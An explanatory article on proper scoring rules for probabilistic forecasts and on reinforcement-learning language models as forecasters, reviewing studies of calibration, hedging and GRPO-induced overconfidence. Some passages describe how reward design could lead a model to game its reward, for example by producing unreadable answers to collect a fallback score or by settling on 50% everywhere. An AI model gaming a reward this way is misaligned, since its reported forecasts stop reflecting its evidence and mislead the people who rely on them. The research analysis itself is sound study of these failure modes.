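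If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, the credit is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery point out that one can therefore use it to compare single-number and probabilistic forecasts directly.

The third form is an average over quantile levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 · ∫ (pinball loss of the τ-quantile of F) dτ, over τ from 0 to 1

We can check the factor of 2 with a point forecast. If every quantile equals r, the average pinball loss over all levels is half the absolute error, so doubling it gives |r − y|, which is the CRPS of a point forecast. In practice, forecasters state only a few quantiles, but twice the average pinball loss still approximates the CRPS if the levels are roughly evenly spaced.

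The quantile form also shows how little the CRPS depends on the tails. If the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, the expected pinball loss is 0.40 for the true median, 0.18 for the true 90% quantile and 0.03 for the true 99% quantile. Placing the 99% quantile at 4 instead of its true value of 2.33 adds only 0.013 to its expected loss, while an error of the same size in the median adds 0.46. Placing the 99% quantile too low by the same amount adds 0.13, so an upper tail that is too long adds much less loss than one that is too short.

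### Ordered bins

Instead of a continuous distribution, a forecaster may give probabilities for ordered bins, such as inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, and above 3%. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities:

RPS = Σ (P_k − O_k)²

P_k is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in bin k or a lower one, and O_k is 1 if it does and 0 if not. Suppose inflation comes in below 2%, the lowest of the three bins. One forecaster gave the bins 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gave them 50%, 0% and 50%. Both have a Brier loss of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69, although the first put her remaining probability nearer the outcome. Her ranked score is better, at 0.25 compared with 0.5 for the second.

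With two bins, the ranked score is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event. The CRPS began as the limit of the ranked score as the bins become finer.

### The log score of a density

For a continuous forecast with density f, the log loss is −ln f(y). A density is a probability per unit of the outcome, so it can be greater than 1, and the log loss of a sharp forecast can be negative. The logarithm is essential because, as Gneiting and Raftery show, the density f(y) itself is an improper reward. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, the honest forecast has an expected reward of 0.28, while a forecast squeezed into a tiny interval around 0 has one of nearly 0.40.

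Statisticians disagree about whether a score should depend on the density at the outcome alone. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability given to a small interval around the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Atmospheric scientists preferred scores that also give credit for probability on values near but not equal to the outcome.

The log score also needs a density, which a few quantiles or samples don't supply. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that computing a log score from intervals would require interpolation. If outcomes are recorded only as whole numbers, a forecaster can lower her log loss without limit by putting ever narrower spikes of density on those numbers. Scoring the probability she gives to the recorded whole number, instead of the density there, prevents this.

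### The interval score

Many forecasters give only an interval and the chance that it contains the outcome. If their reward depends only on whether the interval contains the outcome, the best interval stretches from minus infinity to infinity. If it depends only on narrowness, the best interval is a single point. The interval score combines the two. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

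IS = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from y to the interval)

where the distance is zero if the interval contains y. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome lies outside costs 20. Suppose the forecaster moves the upper end up by a small amount d. The extra width always costs her d, and she saves 20d whenever the outcome lies above the interval. The move is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is more than 5%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so her best interval runs from the true 5% quantile to the true 95% quantile. The score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two ends.

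One might instead require 95% coverage in the long run and then prefer the intervals that are narrowest on average. Gneiting and Raftery tested this idea on a simulated series in which the spread of the next value changes at each step. They made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods. The last column below converts their rewards to the loss defined above.

| 95% interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
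| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 4.8 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 7.9 |
| Narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 5.2 |

The method with the narrowest intervals on average shrinks them to a point when the next value is most uncertain, and makes up the lost coverage with intervals that are too wide at steps with little uncertainty. Its forecasts are overconfident on the hardest cases and hedged on the easiest, yet they look best on coverage and average width. The interval score still ranks them below intervals that reflect the actual uncertainty.

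Epidemiologists often combine interval scores at several levels with the absolute error of the median to form the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* splits the weighted interval score into parts for the width of the forecast, overprediction and underprediction.

### Too wide or too narrow

Suppose again that the outcome has a standard normal distribution, and that the forecaster reports a normal distribution with the right mean but standard deviation s. Her expected losses are

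- CRPS: √(2/π) · √(1 + s²) − s/√π
- log loss: ½ ln(2π) + ln s + 1/(2s²)

The table adds the interval score for the 90% interval of the same forecast.

| Reported standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected log loss | Expected 90% interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (a point at the mean) | 0.798 | infinite | 15.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 2.226 | 6.27 |
| 1 (honest) | 0.564 | 1.419 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 1.737 | 6.58 |

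The honest forecast gets the best expected score under all three rules. Under the CRPS, halving the standard deviation adds 0.046 to the expected loss and doubling it adds 0.092. Under the log loss, halving it adds 0.807 and doubling it adds 0.318. A forecaster who might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction therefore loses more, on average, by being too wide under the CRPS and by being too narrow under the log loss. The 90% interval score penalizes the two errors almost equally.

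Under the CRPS, the penalty for reporting 2 when the truth is 1 is twice the penalty for reporting 0.5. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the CRPS penalty for misreporting is symmetric, so reporting 2 when the truth is 1 carries the same penalty as reporting 1 when the truth is 2. Doubling every number doubles the CRPS, so reporting 1 when the truth is 2 carries twice the penalty of reporting 0.5 when the truth is 1.

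This comparison depends on measuring errors as ratios. Reports of 0.5 and 1.5 both miss the true standard deviation of 1 by 0.5, but the CRPS penalty is larger for the narrow forecast (0.046) than for the wide one (0.028).

The CRPS also penalises complete overconfidence only mildly. A forecaster who reports the mean with no uncertainty has an expected CRPS only 41% above that of the honest forecast, about the same as one who reports the right mean with a standard deviation of 2.83. Under the log loss, the point forecast would have an infinite expected loss.

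A scoring formula can include a term for spread and still be improper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion, used by some statisticians to choose between models, that adds the forecast's variance to its squared error. Variance only adds to this loss, so a forecaster does best by putting all the probability on the mean. The log loss for a normal forecast also contains the squared error and the spread, but it divides the squared error by the variance, so claiming a tiny variance risks a large loss.

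### An outcome with two likely values

An honest forecast of a number need not peak in the middle. For example, a court might be equally likely to award a company nothing or 10 million dollars. The table gives the CRPS, in millions of dollars, of five forecasts of that award.

| Forecast | CRPS if the award is 0 | CRPS if the award is 10 | Expected CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% on 0, 50% on 10 (honest) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
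| Normal, mean 5, standard deviation 5 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| A point at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A point at 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

For the honest forecast, the average distance from a draw to the outcome and the average distance between two draws are both 5, which gives 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. For the uniform forecast, the average distance to the outcome is also 5, but two draws are 3.33 apart on average, which gives 5 − 1.67 = 3.33.

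The vague uniform forecast is worse than the honest one because it spreads probability over awards that the court will never make. But it is also narrower, with a standard deviation of 2.9 rather than 5. A reward that only penalised width would push the forecaster away from the honest forecast here.

Choosing a value in the middle doesn't help either. A point forecast of 5 is always 5 away from the outcome, and its expected CRPS is twice the honest forecaster's. Every other point from 0 to 10 has the same expected CRPS. A risk-averse forecaster may still prefer 5 because its loss is certain. If she had to give a single number and were scored by squared error, she would have a stronger reason to choose 5, even though 5 cannot occur. Its expected loss would be 25, against 50 for a guess of 0.

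The log loss separates the forecasts more sharply. If the forecasters give probabilities to the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10, the honest forecast has a log loss of 0.69, an even spread has 2.40, and certainty about 5 has an infinite loss.

### Units, and how to remove them

The CRPS, pinball loss and interval score are in the same units as the outcome. For an honest normal forecast, the expected CRPS is about 0.56 times the standard deviation. That is 113 points for a stock index with a standard deviation of 200 points, and 0.11 percentage points for an unemployment rate with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The unemployment forecast hardly affects a plain average of the two. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that the model with better forecasts of the more uncertain quantity tends to have the better average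 CRPS, even if it is much worse on the other quantity.

The log score doesn't have this problem. Switching from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100, which adds 4.6 to every forecaster's loss but doesn't change the differences between forecasters.

Sometimes the dependence on scale is desirable. In Bolin and Wallin's example, a model forecasts cases of a disease in counties of different sizes, and giving every county equal weight would make each person in a small county count for more than each person in a large one. In many other sets of questions, the units are arbitrary, so the resulting weights have no justification.

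The simplest remedy is to divide each score by a number fixed before the outcome is known, such as the county's population or the past variability of the series. This changes only how much each question counts, so the score stays proper. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, the M4 forecasting competition of 2018 used a scaled interval score, and its successor, M5, used a scaled pinball loss.

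One can also apply the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome before computing the score. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend logarithms as a useful option for epidemics. On a log scale, forecasts of 50 and 200 are equally far from an outcome of 100, and the CRPS measures something close to relative error. The score remains proper because it is applied to a forecast of a different quantity, the logarithm of the number of cases. Zero has no logarithm, so data with zeros need a small offset, such as adding 1 to every number, and the choice of offset changes how much weight small outcomes get.

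Bosse and colleagues scored forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations with and without a log transformation. Without it, the average score grew roughly as the median forecast raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89, so a location with ten times as many expected cases weighed about seven or eight times as much. With it, expected scores for case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000 differed only by a factor of about two. On the original scale, models lost most by missing the downturn after a peak, whereas on the log scale the penalty was heavier for missing an upswing while numbers were still low. The transformation also changed the ranking of the models considerably, although the combined forecast of all the models still ranked first.

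Bolin and Wallin's own remedy is the scaled CRPS, which divides the average distance to the outcome by the forecast's own spread. Written as a loss, it is

scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ · ln E|X − X′|

The ratio alone would reward forecasts for being too wide. In the standard normal example, it equals 1 for the honest forecast and falls towards 0.71 as the forecast becomes infinitely wide. The logarithm penalises spread, which makes the score proper again. The expected scaled CRPS is 1.29, 1.06 and 1.20 for reported standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. A forecast half as wide as the honest one therefore scores worse than one twice as wide, as under the log loss but not the ordinary CRPS. Adopting the scaled version to remove units thus also changes how heavily hedging is penalised relative to overconfidence.

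Other rescalings can break propriety:

| Rescaling | Proper? | What a forecaster gains by misreporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by a number fixed in advance | Yes | Nothing |
| Transform forecast and outcome alike, then score | Yes | Nothing |
| Scaled CRPS | Yes | Nothing |
| Divide by the forecast's own spread, without the log term | No | A lower loss for excess width |
| Divide the score by the outcome | No | A lower loss for leaning towards small outcomes |
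| Take the logarithm of the finished score | No | A lower loss for overconfidence |

Dividing a score by the outcome, as a percentage error does, can reward a dishonest forecast. If the outcome is equally likely to be 10 or 100, the division gives the score ten times as much weight when the outcome is 10, so the best report puts 91% on 10 and 9% on 100. Taking the logarithm of the finished score can also reward dishonesty. In the court example, a forecaster who always says 0 has a CRPS of zero half the time, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so she beats the honest forecaster.

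Skill scores are also improper in general, but Bosse and colleagues say that using them to rescale average scores is established practice and largely unproblematic. Subtracting the reference forecast's score always keeps a proper score proper, because the forecaster's report cannot affect the amount subtracted.

Extreme outcomes can dominate an average much as large units do, and they tend to favour wider forecasts. Bolin and Wallin compare two models on two quantities. Both models predict the first quantity correctly, with standard deviations of 0.01 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. Both miss the second quantity by more than four units, but the second model's forecast is slightly closer and slightly wider. The second model has the better average CRPS, 1.97 against 2.02, and the better average log loss, 6.38 against 6.42, even though its forecast of the first quantity is ten times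 wider. The first model does better on the scaled CRPS.

To limit the effect of such surprises, Bolin and Wallin cap every distance in the CRPS formula at a fixed value, both between a draw and the outcome and between two draws. The resulting score is still proper, whereas clipping the finished CRPS makes it improper. If the CRPS in the court example is clipped at 4, a forecaster who always says 0 expects a loss of 2, while the honest forecaster still expects 2.5. If the distances are capped at 4 instead, the honest forecaster expects a loss of 1 and the one who always says 0 expects 2.

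## How is a scoring rule used as a reward, and what do the trained models learn?

To train a language model with a scoring rule, researchers ask it about events whose outcomes they already know, score its forecasts, and make the better-scoring responses more likely. Models trained this way usually score better, and where researchers checked calibration, it usually improved too. But few studies measured sharpness, and in one study the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

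### One training step

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles. Each question goes through these stages:

1. The model receives the question and news published before a cutoff date. The researchers withhold everything later. The event also resolved after the model's original training data ends, so the model cannot have memorised the outcome.
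2. The model writes four rollouts, each ending in a probability.
3. A program extracts the probability p from each rollout and keeps it between 0.001 and 0.999.
4. The program looks up the outcome. A separate language model has already established it from later news, without seeing any forecasts.
5. The reward is the log score of that probability.
6. The baseline for each rollout's advantage is the average reward of the four.
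7. An optimiser updates the network, applying the same advantage to every token in a rollout, including the reasoning.

Suppose the four rollouts state 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%, and events like this one happen 70% of the time.

| Stated probability | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | −0.41 | +0.59 | −0.11 |
| 55% | −0.09 | +0.30 | +0.03 |
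| 70% | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| 85% | +0.35 | −0.79 | 0.00 |

The correct forecast has the highest average advantage, although an extreme forecast beats it whatever happens on a single question.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise slows learning by training a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer. In another, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes-or-no outcome with that chance, and scored the model against the outcome. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of the answers right in the first version and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for using the right format got about 67.5%, so the random outcomes had taught the model nothing useful. The measure is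 strict, since an answer of 48 counts as wrong when the correct answer is 50, and 512 examples is few for such a noisy reward.

### How this differs from supervised training

In supervised training on the same loss, the network outputs p as a number, and the optimiser differentiates the loss with respect to that number. If the network computes p from a raw output z with the logistic function, the derivative of the log loss with respect to z is p − y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happened gives a derivative of −0.3, so a single forecast is enough to determine which direction to move z and how strongly.

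In reinforcement learning, the model writes "70%" as text, and the reward is just a number attached to that text. The update follows

gradient of the expected reward = average of (advantage × gradient of log π(text))

where π(text) is the probability that the policy writes that text. The update can therefore only compare responses that the model has actually written. If the right answer is 30% and all four rollouts lie between 60% and 80%, training makes the lowest one more likely on average, but nothing points directly to 30%.

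Turtel and colleagues explain that maximising the expected log score amounts to maximising the likelihood of the outcomes, so the two methods aim at the same forecasts. Reinforcement learning also trains the steps that lead to the forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on newly resolved events. Its updates also cover the model's search queries, but not the text that the search tool returns, because the model didn't write it.

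If all four rollouts forecast 50%, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the question has no effect on the model. A policy that always writes 50% can therefore get stuck hedging, even though a proper scoring rule does not itself favor 50%. A supervised learner at 50% would still receive a correction of 0.5 toward the actual outcome.

### Why training makes forecasts more consistent

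A language model asked the same question several times often states different probabilities. Let p̄ be the average of those probabilities and Var(p) their variance. For either outcome y, the average Brier loss over the rollouts is

average of (p − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + Var(p)

This is Jensen's inequality for squared error, with the size of the gap written out. A policy that scatters its forecasts has a higher expected loss than one that always gives their average, and the difference equals the variance of the forecasts. For example, if the true chance is 70%, a policy that forecasts 50% half the time and 90% the other half has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for one that always forecasts 70%. Log loss also penalises scatter, because it is convex in p.

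Training on either rule therefore rewards consistency, which can look like hedging. If a model that answered 50% and 90% equally often on the same question now always answers 70%, its individual forecasts are less extreme. But its average forecast is unchanged, and the variation between its earlier answers carried no information about the event.

Two rollouts that use different articles may reasonably give different probabilities. The average of their forecasts would still score at least as well as the average of their individual scores, but neither rollout can compute it because neither has access to the other's evidence.

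Turtel and colleagues tested whether their model improved because training made its answers more consistent. They asked the untrained model each question seven times and took the median. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this lowered the Brier loss from 0.247 to 0.239, whereas training lowered it to 0.179. On 500 generated questions, the median scored slightly worse than a single response (0.248 against 0.243), which can happen because Jensen's inequality rules out a worse expected score for the mean of the responses but not for the median. More consistent answers can therefore explain only a small part of the gain from training.

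When a forecast is read from the spread of a model's sampled answers, rather than from a distribution the model states, the same pressure towards consistency removes that spread. Suppose a model answers each question with one number, such as next month's inflation rate, and the reward is minus the squared error. The best policy is to give the same number every time the question is asked. If a researcher samples a hundred answers and treats their spread as uncertainty, the model will seem certain, however uncertain the outcome is. Scoring a sampled distribution properly requires a reward that depends on several samples together.

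### Answers without a usable probability

Designers have to decide what reward to give rollouts that run out of tokens or end without a valid number. Most give them the worst possible score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses a Brier loss of 1 during training, the same as for a forecast that was certain and wrong. So do *FutureWorld* and Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on questions with several possible outcomes, where the Brier loss can reach 2, and assigns that maximum plus a penalty for bad formatting. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) is more lenient and gives a reward of 0.55 to a rollout that submits nothing, which is equivalent to a Brier loss of 0.45, or to having given the actual outcome a 33% chance.

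A common alternative when evaluating models is to give an unreadable answer a fallback loss of 0.25, the loss from a forecast of 50%. An honest forecaster's expected loss, q(1 − q), is never more than 0.25, so she never gains by leaving the question blank. But an overconfident forecaster who says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time has an expected loss of 0.33, and an unreadable answer would lower her loss by 0.08. As a training reward, this fallback could therefore teach an overconfident model to produce unreadable text instead of correcting its probabilities. With a fallback loss below 0.25, even an honest forecaster would sometimes do better to leave a question blank. At 0.20, this would be true for every event that she thinks has a chance between 28% and 72%.

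A harsh penalty for unreadable answers removes the incentive to give them, but a model can still answer "50%" and lose 0.25 whatever the outcome. This quickly improves the score of a badly overconfident model.

Ye and colleagues tried a log reward that treats the probability of the actual outcome as 0.001 whenever it is lower, and they show that this makes the rule improper. If an event has a 99.95% chance, a forecaster does better to report 100%, because the limit caps the loss if the event doesn't happen. *Future-as-Label* instead limits the reported probability itself to between 0.001 and 0.999. This keeps the rule proper, although reports beyond the same limit all get equal scores.

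### Better scores, and where they came from

The table gives results from three of these studies. The first four rows use the yes-or-no Brier loss, and the last two use the Brier loss summed over all outcomes. The final column gives the loss of a forecaster who ignores the content of the questions.

| Study and test questions | Model | Reward | Brier loss before and after training | Uninformed forecast |
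| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtel and colleagues, Metaculus | Qwen3-32B | Log | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.250 (always 50%) |
| Turtel and colleagues, generated questions | Qwen3-32B | Log | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.250 (always 50%) |
| Thinking Machines, prediction markets | Qwen3.8-27B | Brier | 0.200 → 0.171 | 0.229 (base rate) |
| Thinking Machines, prediction markets | GLM-5.3 | Brier | 0.205 → 0.153 | 0.229 (base rate) |
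| Ye and colleagues, Forecast-Dojo | GLM-4.5-Air | Brier | 0.731 → 0.626 | 0.771 (equal chances) |
| Ye and colleagues, FutureX | GLM-4.5-Air | Brier | 0.612 → 0.528 | 0.680 (equal chances) |

The rows come from different questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Many papers also leave out details of how they ran their models, which is why the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids such rankings.

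Turtel and colleagues report the clearest evidence of better calibration. Their model's ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.104 on the Metaculus questions and from 0.173 to 0.060 on the generated ones. They don't report resolution, but we can roughly estimate how much it improved on the Metaculus questions. If the gap between stated probability and observed frequency were the same size in every bin, Murphy's reliability term would equal the ECE squared. That term would have fallen by 0.036, about half of the 0.068 improvement in the Brier loss, and better resolution would account for the rest. The gaps almost certainly differ between bins, so calibration's true share could be higher or lower.

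Before training, the model's log loss on Metaculus was 0.721, worse than the 0.693 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Training reduced the loss to 0.574, so the model did not simply learn to answer 50%. A constant forecast equal to the base rate is harder to beat, but the researchers don't compare the model with one. If only 23% of the Metaculus events had happened, always answering 23% would have matched the trained model's Brier loss. The researchers also don't measure sharpness, so it is unclear whether the trained model's forecasts are closer to 50% than the untrained model's.

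Thinking Machines trained models on 1,024 questions, with prepared background material and no search, and tested them on 256 later questions. Training raised the Brier skill score, measured relative to a base-rate forecast, from 13% to 26% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 11% to 33% for GLM-5.3. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% also rose, from 73% to 75% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 73% to 78% for GLM-5.3. Making forecasts more or less extreme without moving them across 50% would not have changed that share, so the models learned more than how confident to be.

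The trained models may still not have learned much about individual questions. The recipe turns a football match into three questions, one for each team and one for a draw, and at most one of them can resolve yes. A model that learns to lower all its probabilities on such questions improves its calibration and accuracy without getting better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. AUC would show whether the models had also improved at separating them, but the recipe doesn't report AUC, ECE or any measure of sharpness. The scores also fluctuate a lot. GLM-5.3's Brier loss rose from 0.175 after 16 steps to 0.194 after 48, then fell to 0.159 after 64.

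### Models that learned to answer 50%

In one set of experiments, Levy trained Qwen2.5 models to forecast resolved questions from the sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, and their reward depended on the actual outcomes. They hedged completely, consistently settling on 50% for every question, with a Brier loss of 0.25.

Levy blames the noise in the outcomes, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the three studies in the table also trained on outcomes and their models improved. Those studies used much larger models and more reliable background material than Levy, whose tool let the model request a range of characters from one article at a time. In a later note, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the group standard deviation, which can distort a model's probabilities, and says this weakens the outcome-based results. Once nearly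 every rollout forecast 50%, the rewards would have differed little, which would also have made it hard for training to move the models away from that forecast.

A 50% forecast is the best constant forecast only if exactly half of the questions resolved yes. The models learned to avoid large losses without learning the base rate. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the models also ignored useful evidence.

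Levy then replaced the outcomes with market prices. For 512 of the most heavily traded questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, the reward was minus the cross-entropy between the model's probability p and the market price m:

−(m · ln p + (1 − m) · ln(1 − p))

This is the expected log loss if the price is the true probability, so the model does best by matching the price, and luck plays no part. On the last 128 questions, which the models had not yet seen, the average loss was:

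| Model | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | not trained |

Always answering 50% scores 0.693 whatever the price. All three small models did worse than that before training and better after. Larger models did no better after training than smaller ones, and Levy concludes that the short news summaries in the prompts limited them all.

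These figures measure agreement with the market, not calibration or resolution against real outcomes, and Levy doesn't report sharpness for the trained models. The figures also might not show that the models learned to tell the questions apart. If the average price was about 14%, a model that answered 14% to every question would have a loss of about 0.40.

### The information gap and the reporting gap

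A forecast can be vague because the model understates what its evidence supports, or because it has little evidence. Ye and colleagues separate the two. Their agent searches an archive of dated news articles, reads some of them, runs calculations and then states its probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, let

- q be the probability that the whole archive supports on the forecast date
- h be the probability that the material the agent retrieved supports
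- p be the probability the agent reports

Compared with an ideal forecaster who has used the whole archive, the agent's extra expected Brier loss is

average of (q − p)² = average of (q − h)² + average of (h − p)²

The first term on the right is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap. There is no cross term because h is the average of q over all cases where the agent would retrieve the same material. Ye and colleagues prove a corresponding result for every strictly proper rule, assuming that the outcome doesn't leak into the archive or the report.

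Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates, and the archive contains a speech by its governor. Half of such speeches imply a 90% chance of a cut and the other half a 30% chance. An agent that hasn't read the speech should say 60%. If it does, its reporting gap is zero and its information gap is 0.3², or 0.09. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and stretching them away from 50% would make them worse. They are vague because the agent didn't look further, not because it hedged on what it had read.

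The reward encourages the model to search further. Rollouts that find the speech score better on average, so training makes the searches that led to it more likely. This only works if some rollouts find the speech.

To see which gap had shrunk, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air retrieved before and after training. They then had several models forecast from each collection without searching. The figures are Brier losses on Forecast-Dojo, a set of dated Polymarket questions.

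| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model did slightly better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained GLM-4.5-Air beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from how the model used its evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra still scored 0.016 better than the trained model on the same articles, so the trained model could report better forecasts from the same evidence, although GPT-5.6 Terra may also have had more background knowledge.

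Part of the reporting gain came from correcting overconfidence. Without articles, the untrained model's loss was 0.801, worse than the 0.771 from giving every outcome an equal chance, so moving its forecasts towards equal chances would have lowered its loss. The trained model's loss was 0.765, about the same as that of the equal-chances forecast. Resolution probably improved too. With its own searches, the trained agent's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%, and recalibration alone rarely changes which outcome is ranked first.

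Ye and colleagues don't settle this directly. They report Murphy's split and the entropy of the forecasts, a measure of sharpness, only when comparing two versions of GRPO. They also tell the agent in its prompt that "Both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you". The prompt included this warning before training too, so the warning doesn't explain the improvement, but it may affect how bold the forecasts are.

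Training on several dates per event helped most when the outcome was far off. The agent forecast each event on at least three dates, and all of those forecasts were scored against the same eventual outcome. This is fair because each forecast is compared only with other rollouts for the same date. The agent had a Brier loss of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for an agent trained on a single date per event. The difference was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the outcome and 0.017 for those made within three days of it.

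Training a model without search can make it search less when it later has the tools. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with an earlier method, OpenForecaster, which supplies fixed articles and rewards a single answer with a stated confidence. Given search tools, this model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, against 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier loss was also worse, at 0.765 against 0.731. That comparison puts the trained model at a disadvantage, however, because the scoring had to spread its remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes.

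A model trained with search can learn to search less. Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions with a Brier reward and up to three web searches per question. Its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. They interpret the drop in searches as discipline, because the trained model less often repeats searches that returned nothing. The calibration figures cover only submitted forecasts, and the untrained model submitted forecasts for only 79% of the questions, so part of the change in calibration may come from the difference in which questions were counted.

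The trained model's Brier loss on 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, and the market price scored 0.189. On the 104 questions where the market was least certain, the trained model's loss was 0.274. If a set of yes-or-no forecasts has a loss above 0.25, moving every forecast halfway to 50% lowers it. These scores suggest that the model's forecasts were still too bold for the evidence it had found, though with so few questions the excess over 0.25 could be chance.

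## Can the training algorithm make forecasts overconfident?

A proper scoring rule gives the honest forecast the best average reward, but some training algorithms alter the rewards before using them. GRPO, one of the most common, divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When outcomes are random, this division favours forecasts that are too extreme.

### Four algorithms on the same data

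Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compared four ways of computing the advantage, with the log score as the reward each time:

- GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
- GRPO without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean.
- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group.
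- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction.

Their first experiment used artificial data, so they knew the true chances. They sorted 10,000 yes-or-no questions into 20 categories, gave each category a random chance of "yes" between 0 and 1, and used that chance to draw the answer to each question in the category. The "language model" was only a table that held, for each category, the probability of giving each of 99 forecasts from 1% to 99%. It did no reasoning, so bad reasoning could not explain a bad forecast.

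When trained with GRPO, the model answered 1% for every category with a true chance below one half and 99% for every category with a true chance above it. When trained with the other three algorithms, it gave answers close to the true chances.

The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real biological data. In an earlier study, biologists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. Qwen3-4B had to give the probability that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. Bereket and Leskovec balanced the questions so that the answer to half of them was yes, and tested the model on genes it had not seen in training.

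| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUC, artificial data | ECE, CRISPR | AUC, CRISPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, was almost the same for all four algorithms, about 75% on the artificial data and 67% or 68% on CRISPR. Checking accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the overconfidence. On the artificial data, the GRPO model always answered 1% or 99% and was right 75.1% of the time. Its ECE was 23.9 points, the gap between 99% and 75.1%.

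The lower AUC shows that GRPO also reduced the model's ability to rank events. The model gave 99% to both a category with a 60% chance and one with a 95% chance, so no later correction could separate them.

GRPO also did badly on the reward it was supposed to maximise. On the CRISPR data, its average reward on validation questions began to fall early in training. Bereket and Leskovec still evaluated it at the same late step as the others, to see what continued training would do. Stopping when the validation reward peaked would probably have produced a less overconfident model.

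They also tested whether clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability, causes the overconfidence. GRPO's ECE on the artificial data was 0.239 both with and without clipping, and the other algorithms' ECE never exceeded 0.008.

### Why the division favours extreme forecasts

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and two rollouts forecast 90% and 99%. Under the Brier reward, the 99% forecast scores 0.0099 higher if the event happens and 0.1701 lower if it doesn't. The possible loss is about 17 times the possible gain, so the 99% forecast has the higher expected reward only if the event's chance is above 94.5%.

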